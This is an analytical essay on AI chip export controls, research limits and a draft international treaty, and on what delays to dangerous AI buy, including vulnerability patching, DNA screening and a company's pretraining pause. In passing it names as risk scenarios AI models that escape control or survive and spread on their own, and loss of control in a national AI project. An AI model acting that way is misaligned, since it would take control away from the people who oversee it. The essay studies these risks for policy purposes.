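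Secrecy looks about twice as effective in these results, partly because the model includes a 50 per cent cut in the spread of methods but only a 25 per cent cut in the follower's research speed. In a simpler version of the model, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the delay, so the better policy is the one that lets a government make the larger cut. All these figures come from an illustrative scenario, and nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader.

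Methods are hard to keep secret. Scher notes that many are small pieces of knowledge, and expects secrecy to delay a rival at first but to give no lasting assurance. The AI Futures Project notes that companies learn about each other's methods by using rival models, reading published documentation and hiring each other's staff. It warns that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base.

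### Why slowing research adds more than taking away chips

The delay is ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *h*), so doubling it by taking away chips requires increasing a tenfold shortfall to a hundredfold one. If the actor's compute is constant, halving the pace of algorithmic progress also doubles the delay. The compute needed would then fall tenfold every two years instead of every year.

| Algorithmic progress | Tenfold shortfall | Hundredfold shortfall | Tenfold shortfall, actor's compute doubles yearly |
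|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 10 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| *g* = 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| *g* = 1.5 | 5.7 years | 11 years | 2.1 years |
| *g* = 1.1 | 24 years | 48 years | 2.9 years |
| *g* = 1 (no progress) | no end | no end | 3.3 years |

Cutting *g* from 10 to 1.5 lengthens the delay nearly sixfold, while a further tenfold cut in chips only doubles it. But the last column shows that research limits are not enough without chip limits. An actor that doubles its compute every year makes up a tenfold shortfall in 3.3 years even if algorithms never improve.

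Slower research would also delay small groups, which chip controls barely affect. The criminal group in the first section had to wait eight years until its ten chips were enough to train the model. If algorithms improved half as fast, it would wait 16 years, unless somebody published the model's weights first.

These gains depend on slowing the progress that the denied actor can learn from, wherever it happens. A research ban in one country would reduce *g* only to the extent that other countries relied on its discoveries.

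Barnett and colleagues describe a different approach, a worldwide halt to the production of AI chips. Rival states could easily verify the halt, because advanced chip factories are large and few. The paper suggests that this could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without limits on research. That is hard to reconcile with the measured rates of algorithmic progress. At *g* = 3, after 20 years, better algorithms would let the existing chips do the work of 3.5 billion times as many. A delay of decades is plausible only if algorithmic progress nearly stops when compute stops growing, as it does in models where compute is the only input to research.

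### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 is the most detailed proposal to limit both chips and research. They aim to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. Unlike export controls, the treaty would stop the leaders in AI as well as the followers.

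The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Within 120 days, members would put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Companies could keep running existing models. By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

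The treaty would ban or closely monitor research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for restricting research besides the steady fall in compute requirements. A single discovery can suddenly cut the compute needed, as the transformer did by an estimated factor of 7.2. And an entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

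Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects. Only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which helps. But many useful experiments use too few chips for inspectors to detect them reliably. The problem would get much worse if AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but no experts.

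Scher's speculative guess is that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a cut to 10 per cent would stretch a 12-month delay to ten years. In Greenblatt's model, a tenth of the researchers with all their former chips would still progress at 28 per cent of the old speed, which would stretch the same delay to about three and a half years.

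### Which losses governments could not reverse

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett examines what could stop governments from restraining AI later if they decided they had to. Assuming a system of restraint like the draft treaty, Barnett concludes that holding back progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, because better algorithms would otherwise soon undermine any fixed limit on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), from outside Barnett's institute, describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance.

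Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option and judges how reversible each one is.

| Reversibility | What governments could lose control of |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive and spread on their own |
| Difficult | Tracking existing chips; tracking new production; training across scattered clusters; research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
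| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Nobody can make researchers forget a published method, so if a research ban starts a year late at *g* = 10, the compute requirement stays at a tenth of what it would have been if the ban had started on time. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem either, because training leaves many copies on many chips and no government could prove to a rival that it had erased them all.

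There would also be no clear warning before it was too late. Barnett therefore recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing monitoring tools now, and the paper considers the cost relatively small. That is a good argument for keeping the option open, but it doesn't show that governments should use it.

### Objections to the treaty

A system that tracks chips, inspects computers and interviews researchers could help a government repress its critics. Scher acknowledges this and says some of the methods would need extremely careful safeguards. Scher and colleagues answer that the current course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. Their answer is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely, and it gives little reason to accept such surveillance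 merely to delay a model that helps with pathogens.

Under the treaty, people would also forgo new medical, scientific and economic benefits from more capable general models, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept these losses, arguing that people could keep using today's AI and that specialised systems could still improve. But because the treaty would allow people to keep using today's AI, it would do little about dangerous abilities in models that anyone can already download.

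The most practical objection is that states will not agree. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but expect it to appear if leaders come to believe that the risk of extinction is even 10 per cent. They suggest taking smaller steps in the meantime, such as sharing information. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years.

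Even a successful agreement could become harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so the time a secret project would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The shorter that time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only 11 months. These dates depend on invented values for what each government wants, but they suggest that a long pause also needs a limit on new chips, which the draft treaty allows its members to impose.

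## What can be done with the time?

Governments and companies can use a delay to make a capability less harmful before it spreads. They can fix software, check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, prepare vaccines and negotiate with rivals. Some of this work takes weeks and some takes more than a decade, but the best guess is that chip controls now delay Chinese developers by two to three months.

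### When the buffer opens and closes

An adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when those who would misuse it can get it. The buffer can be longer than the lag, because a good forecast may come before even the leading company has the capability.

Toner suggests making the buffer start earlier and end later. Limited restrictions can delay its end, as happens when companies keep a new frontier model private and open equivalents appear months or years afterwards. Better forecasts can make it start earlier. AI companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and the results can give early warning. A forecast that arrives three months sooner adds as much time as a chip control that delays the first open release by three months, and probably costs far less. But governments may be slow to spend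 money on a danger that nobody has demonstrated yet.

In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help a novice make a known pathogen, because OpenAI had just described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. That buffer may be nearly over, since SaferAI's tests suggest that open-weight models are now only a few months behind on biological tasks.

Toner admits that the strategy could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer.

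### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Chip controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three by reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread.

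"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts adaptive measures by the step towards harm each one blocks. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the group less likely to try, for instance through international agreements to track and prosecute such attackers. Defence makes the attempt fail, because the grid operator has already patched its software. Remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds, with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

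Adaptations such as hospital generators work just as well after the compute needed for an attack has fallen a hundredfold, while a limit on chips becomes less effective. Adaptation also doesn't restrict useful applications of AI. Removing virology from a model's knowledge might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and medical researchers.

Society has to identify a risk, choose a response and carry it out, and the last step can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades to introduce after its dangers were widely understood. They blame such failures on a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. More time alone does not fix any of these problems.

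### How long protection takes

| Measure | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported software flaw | Anthropic's limit before it publishes the flaw | 90 days, falling to 30–45 in 2027 |
| Install the fix | Flaws that attackers exploit | About 3 months |
| Replace industrial control equipment | Normal service life | 10–15 years |
| Require DNA screening | US order of 2023 to planned start | 18 months |
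| Develop a vaccine | Covid-19, from genome to first authorisation | 11 months |
| Negotiate verification | New START nuclear treaty, from start of talks to signing | 1 year |

Software makers will soon have less time to fix flaws before Anthropic discloses them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets the new limits at 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the limits are shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

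A fix protects only those who install it. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. GLM-5.3 has turned a newly published fix into a working attack in 12 hours, so publishing a fix can now increase the danger for anyone slow to install it.

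Power stations and waterworks often can't install updates quickly, because their equipment is old and has to keep running. Components of industrial control systems typically last 10 to 15 years, according to NIST, the American standards agency. No plausible chip control lasts long enough for operators to replace all of this equipment, but they can disconnect old equipment from the internet much sooner.

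For DNA screening, politics has taken longer than the technical work. Many companies that make DNA to order already check requests against lists of dangerous sequences, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a rule requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. The rule was due to apply from April 2025, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

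The Covid-19 vaccines were developed quickly because scientists had spent years working on related viruses. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut development time to 100 days, which would require trial sites, factories and prototype vaccines to be ready before an outbreak. The other measures Toner suggests for biology, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks, also have to be in place beforehand.

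Verified agreements take at least as long. The United States and Russia signed New START after a year of talks, but they had already spent 15 years inspecting each other's weapons under an earlier treaty. Talks on adding inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons ran from 1995 to 2001 and failed. An agreement on AI would have no earlier inspection system to build on.

Of these measures, only software fixes can be finished in two or three months. The others have to start by the time someone forecasts the capability.

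### Cybersecurity in 2026

Cybersecurity has already provided a test of whether people use the time. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about 50 partners instead of the public, so that they could first find and fix flaws in important software (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By early June, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws. Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain.

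The partners had about five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. The best guess is that chip controls accounted for about half of that time.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. The table gives the open-source results as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
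| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

The last number comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in early September, around the time the buffer closed, and only 15 more in the next eight weeks. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 valid flaws that the ledger did not mark as fixed.

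VulnCheck's count understates what the project achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard and found 629 fixes, including those by maintainers who never replied to the report, but this is still only 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which may be the larger part of the benefit. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

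The main obstacle was a shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months and reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. At that rate of 1,000 a month, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. Two more months of delay would have allowed 2,000 more reviews, while doubling the number of reviewers would have allowed 6,000 more in the same six months.

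Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to people with even less time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had recorded 34 such reports by November. They had rejected 19, rated six as minor and had nine left to assess. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. That sample is small, but it also suggests that careful checking matters more than the number of flaws found.

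VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Fixes may have prevented attacks on some of the others, but nobody can count those attacks. The record is therefore weak evidence about how much harm the project prevented, though it is good evidence that open-source maintainers could not keep up.

### When the leader slows down

A leading company can also use part of its lead to slow down and work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called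 six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead that long.

Delaying a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A model that starts training in January instead of November can use what the company learned in between, so it should be better than one that started on time.

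The six weeks could still be useful, because Anthropic wanted time for safety work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 person-years of work, whether dangerous capabilities arrive two days or six weeks later. Better security for the model weights would also help preserve the delay from chip controls.

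It is harder to judge whether this work makes the next model safer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports many repairs to the company's own systems, but the count doesn't show how serious the problems were. After an earlier slowdown, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

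Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Such a wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model and the waits add up.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
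| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These are Lifland's median estimates and assume that companies apply the wait to each improved model throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and got similar results for superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not provide that much time.

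Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, a lead that chip controls have lengthened by a few months could cover a useful part of the work. If it takes ten years, those extra months are useful mainly for reaching an agreement.

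### Could governments keep dangerous AI from rogue actors for good?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the case for permanent denial that Toner was answering. They want to keep dangerous AI from small pariah states as well as terrorists. They argue that threats of retaliation can restrain a great power, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so governments have to limit what those actors can do.

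Hendrycks and colleagues would control advanced chips much as governments control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its recipient, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were still in place. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. They consider this feasible because few companies make the chips and because compute largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and benchmark performance. They also expect rival powers to cooperate, since none of them wants terrorists to have AI that can be used as a weapon.

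Models trained with more compute tend to be better, but that correlation doesn't mean a particular ability will always need the same amount, so it doesn't support permanent denial. The proposed inspections have a similar weakness, because satellites can find an undeclared data centre but not eight chips in a house.

Toner replies that indefinite denial is the wrong goal, because a serious attempt would fail and damage freedom as it spread to smaller and smaller users. But Toner does not reject the individual measures. Tracking features in chips, for instance, might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

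The case for strict denial is strongest in biology, where one successful attack could kill millions and a vaccine would come too late for many of them. Toner accepts that adaptation might not prevent such a catastrophe. That possibility makes denial more desirable, but it doesn't make denial easier to achieve.

The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Toner finds that many people who argue for non-proliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time to prepare, which Toner also supports. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to mean permanent denial. The difference would start to matter once a dangerous model could run on a gaming chip. Their approach would then require governments to monitor home computers, while Toner's would rely on the defences already in place.

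## What is the delay worth if nothing is done with it?

A delay can prevent harm even if nothing is done with it, because whoever gets a dangerous capability later has less time to use it. The benefit is usually small, but it is larger if defences are improving anyway or if the delay determines which of two rival states gets the capability first. The net effect can also be negative, because chip controls have drawbacks that may outlast the delay.

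### Three kinds of danger

Researchers distinguish a step risk, which comes from entering a new situation, from a state risk, which comes from staying in one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A company takes a step risk when it trains a new kind of model that might escape its control. A terrorist group with a model that can help make pathogens creates a state risk, because it could attack in any year.

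Delay alone does not reduce a step risk. If a company's first such model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance is still 10 per cent a year later. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this point about a series of dangerous experiments. Stopping before the most advanced experiments can lower the risk, but changing only their dates leaves it the same. If the disaster would kill the people in danger, a year's delay still gives each of them about five more weeks of life on average, which is 10 per cent of a year.

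A state risk adds up over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hostile group gets a capability one year from now, that the risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent in each year the group has it, and that the danger ends 20 years from now. The group has the capability for 19 years, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or 31.9 per cent. If controls delay the group by another year, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or 30.5 per cent, so the unused year lowers the total risk by 1.4 percentage points. If people use the year to build defences that halve the yearly risk, the total falls to 16.5 per cent.

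General defences may also improve without anyone responding to this particular threat, for example as companies replace old software. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 2 per cent and falls by a tenth each calendar year, whether or not the group has the capability yet. An unused year of delay then removes about 11 per cent of the total risk, compared with 4 per cent when the yearly risk is constant, because it removes the most dangerous year.

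| Danger (invented figures) | Arrival after one year | Arrival after two, year unused | Arrival after two, defences halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% gamble on arrival | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2% a year | 31.9% | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| 2% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 16.0% | 14.3% | 7.4% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example of defences that improve with time. The yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is the number of years that have passed. If technology grows more slowly than (1 + *t*), the total risk stays finite and civilisation may survive indefinitely. If it grows faster, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

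The last column of the table overstates the delay's effect if defenders would have done the same work anyway. If they would have spent a year building the same defences once the group got the capability, the total risk without the delay would have been 18.2 per cent, so the delay itself lowers it by only 1.7 percentage points. More of the reduction is due to the delay when the work would otherwise come too late, as with a vaccine that people need before the first attack.

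An unused year of delay lowers the risk by 1.4 points only if the danger ends at a fixed date. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in science that delays the end of the dangerous period as well as its start. If the danger always lasts for 19 years after the capability arrives, the risk is 31.9 per cent with or without the delay. This could happen if society starts building defences only once it is under threat.

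The gain is also smaller if others already have the capability. If the denied group accounts for only a quarter of the yearly risk, a year's delay in which nothing is done lowers the total risk to 31.5 per cent. A delay of two and a half months, the midpoint of the best-guess range for existing controls on Chinese developers, would lower it to 31.6 per cent even if the denied group were the only source of risk.

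### Why an idle pause by the leader is worse

Some economic models find that idle time makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer that pauses already has a dangerous model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company that stops improving its models but keeps using the best one. If the company later resumes the same path of development, the value of a short pause is

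value per month = *m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the protection that a month of safety research adds, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger from the current model. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks.

Gan applies this to the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In the scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is about 0.002, so a month of pausing lowers the hazard by 0.117. Without any safety research, *m* is zero and the month adds *w* to the hazard. By this formula, a 12-month idle pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 per cent, while the same pause with ordinary safety research would lower it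 to 40 per cent. Gan takes the 40 per cent as an assumption from the AI Futures Project and uses it to set how productive safety research is.

Pausing also becomes less useful as models grow more dangerous. In this scenario, a pause with ordinary safety research does more harm than good if it starts after month 15.9.

Chip controls delay a follower that doesn't have the dangerous model yet, so the follower's *w* is zero while it waits. The leader's models are dangerous in the meantime, but they would be without the controls too. The delay itself therefore adds little danger, even if nobody uses the time.

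Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology could increase risk. If each level of technology carries a certain yearly risk, and the highest levels are safe, moving slowly means spending longer at the dangerous levels. In a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and may be high. But their argument is mainly about speeding up all technology together. They accept that delaying tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may be safer than changing the speed of everything. Chip controls are somewhere between these cases, since they slow a country's medical AI along with its dangerous AI.

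*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that an extra year of research on making superintelligence safe might reduce the risk from AI by about 1 per cent. Other continuing risks to humanity's survival would add only 0.003 per cent in that year. If nobody did the research, the delay would only add that small risk. This comparison leaves out new technologies other than AI, which could be as dangerous as AI, according to the paper.

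### A rival state's lost year

A rival state may never use a capability to cause a catastrophe, but having it could change the balance of power. A longer lead can help the leading state in negotiations or in a crisis. If a crisis serious enough for AI to matter happens once every ten years, there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that one will happen during a three-month delay to one capability. If controls instead keep the rival three months further behind at every stage, the leader has some extra advantage whenever the crisis comes.

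The largest benefit would come from reaching a decisive capability first. Suppose that without controls the rival would reach it between six months before the leader and twelve months after, with every date equally likely. The rival would then have a one-in-three chance of being first. Delaying the rival by three months would cut that chance to one in six. But if the rival would have been at least a year behind without controls, the delay would not change who came first.

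Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman consider when a lead matters in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay republished by Kritik Bakis. If AI will progress to superintelligence, breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and China is racing to the frontier, they recommend chip controls as strict as the government can enforce, because even a narrow lead could prove decisive. If breakthroughs will be easy to copy, they think controls are less useful but can still buy time, unless China has good chips of its own.

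Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) uses the same reasoning to support the opposite policy. It argues that a high-end chip blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was only a few years away, because the country that got there first could gain a permanent advantage. In February, Brookings thought that AI progress had hit a wall and that strict controls would therefore mainly reduce American companies' sales. That premise is now out of date, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later and OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since. But the conditional argument still holds, because a short delay is worth less if no decisive capability is near.

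*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, makes the opposing case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work. Harithas says strategic planners expect the first country to reach it to begin a "hundred-year dynasty". He thinks China can already gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which use about 100,000 chips. By 2030, however, a single frontier model might need millions, and smuggled, modified and domestic chips together would no longer be enough. On this view, controls are worth keeping even when superintelligence is some years away, because they become more effective as training runs grow.

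The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues almost the reverse, that controls could work if transformative AI arrives within two or three years but could backfire if it takes a decade or more, because China would have time to become self-sufficient in chips. Both views can be partly right. So far the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by only two to three months, but China's chip shortage seems to be growing. The delay would then be worth most if a decisive capability arrived around 2030, after the shortage had grown and before Chinese factories could end it.

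Reaching the capability first is not enough to make the lead valuable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that after securing a lead, an American national project would have to keep its AI under control, avoid war, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using that advantage to seize power at home. They rate such a project as low-risk for misuse by terrorists and criminals but high-risk for loss of control and war. If they are right, a longer lead could encourage a government to attempt a very dangerous project.

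A weaker rival might also let the leader move more carefully. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models equal companies racing for a commercial prize. Three companies get through the same takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two companies take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance. Chip controls would have this effect only if they took a competitor out of the race, which a delay of a few months doesn't do. The American companies would still be racing each other.

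### Waiting to learn how dangerous it is

A delay can be valuable even if people only use it to learn more about the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology whose spread nobody can reverse, and which people learn about both by developing it and by waiting. Restraint today keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) similarly finds that society should adopt such a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time.

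Suppose that disconnecting old industrial equipment from the internet would cost $10 billion. There is a 20 per cent chance that a new hacking capability is so dangerous that disconnecting the equipment would prevent $40 billion of damage, and an 80 per cent chance that doing so would prevent none. The expected saving is $8 billion, which is less than the cost, so a government that had to decide now would leave the equipment connected. If a delay lets the government learn how dangerous the capability is before deciding, it can pay for the disconnection only if the danger is real. It then has a 20 per cent chance of a net gain of $30 billion, which is worth $6 billion on average. The delay has no such value if the government would ignore what it learns, or would learn it too late to act.

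Chip controls have an advantage over a general pause because the leading companies keep building and testing models, and everyone can learn from those models before the denied actors have their own. A general pause stops much of this learning. *Technology Speed Limits* says the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. That judgement dates from June 2026, before anyone could download a model with the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3.

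### What an idle delay costs

**Lost benefits.** In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If it went well and raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, those alive today would gain on average from developing it even with a 97 per cent chance that it killed everyone. He also finds that waiting achieves little when safety research progresses slowly.

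This calculation counts only people alive today. It is also a much weaker objection to chip controls than to a worldwide pause, because chip controls let the leading companies continue. Chip controls mainly hurt people in the denied country, who have less AI for medicine and other work, and anyone who would have benefited from that country's discoveries.

**Lost sales.** Nvidia's full allowance of H200s for China in 2026 would have been worth $21 billion to $27 billion at the reported price. According to Brookings, the US government takes a quarter of the sale price. The actual loss is probably smaller, because China restricted the imports itself and Nvidia can sell scarce chips elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten notes that every chip sold to China is one the United States can't use.

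Controls may make China a more self-reliant rival by speeding up its chipmaking, though China wanted its own chips anyway and will lose more compute than it gains over the next few years. Shortages may also push Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten replies that researchers everywhere are already trying as hard as they can to save compute. This is not fully convincing, because Moonshot has achieved strong results with unusually little training compute, though copying may explain some of them.

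China's self-reliance in chips could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that if China depended less on Taiwanese chips, it might think such a war would hurt the United States more than China.

The United States loses bargaining power as China learns to make good chips itself, because an offer to relax chip controls is then worth less to China. If the United States wants to trade the controls for an agreement, doing nothing during the delay wastes the period when it has the most to offer. Relaxing the controls could also give up much of the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* estimated that the looser H200 rules could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone, though few of those chips have arrived.

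Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects to using the controls to bargain. It argues that changes in US policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, and that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to give the United States more time.

**Mistrust.** Sullivan and Feldman think a US-China agreement to limit AI development would be fragile, partly because neither country trusts the other. Bostrom warns that even campaigning for a pause can draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition. Chip controls may do both more strongly, because they target one country. But they could also make an agreement easier to monitor, since a secret project with fewer chips would take longer to catch up. Some people would allow more chip exports to avoid alarming China into working harder. Astral Codex Ten finds this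 odd, because it would keep America's lead small now so that it can be bigger later.

A government that thinks it has an extra year may put off its preparations. In the 2 per cent example, defenders who start work as soon as the capability arrives keep the total risk to 18.2 per cent with no delay from chip controls. If they never do the work because they believe the controls make it unnecessary, the risk is 30.5 per cent even with the extra year.

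Governments may also be wrong about how much time they have. CSIS expects China to hide major advances and thinks the United States might discover them one to two years late. That is longer than any of the measured lags, so a rival could catch up while the leader still believed it was ahead. Bostrom says that a pause that comes too early can seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

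### When the benefit outweighs the cost

| Value of an unused year | Small dangerous group | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Much | The yearly danger is high, defences are improving anyway, and the group can't get the capability elsewhere | The year decides who first reaches a decisive capability, and the leader can handle it safely |
| Little | The danger comes mostly at the moment of arrival, or the group can download an equivalent model | No decisive capability is near, or the leader would have been far ahead anyway |
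| Less than nothing | The delay leads defenders to skip work they would otherwise have done | The controls raise the risk of war or prevent an agreement, and this outweighs the longer lead |

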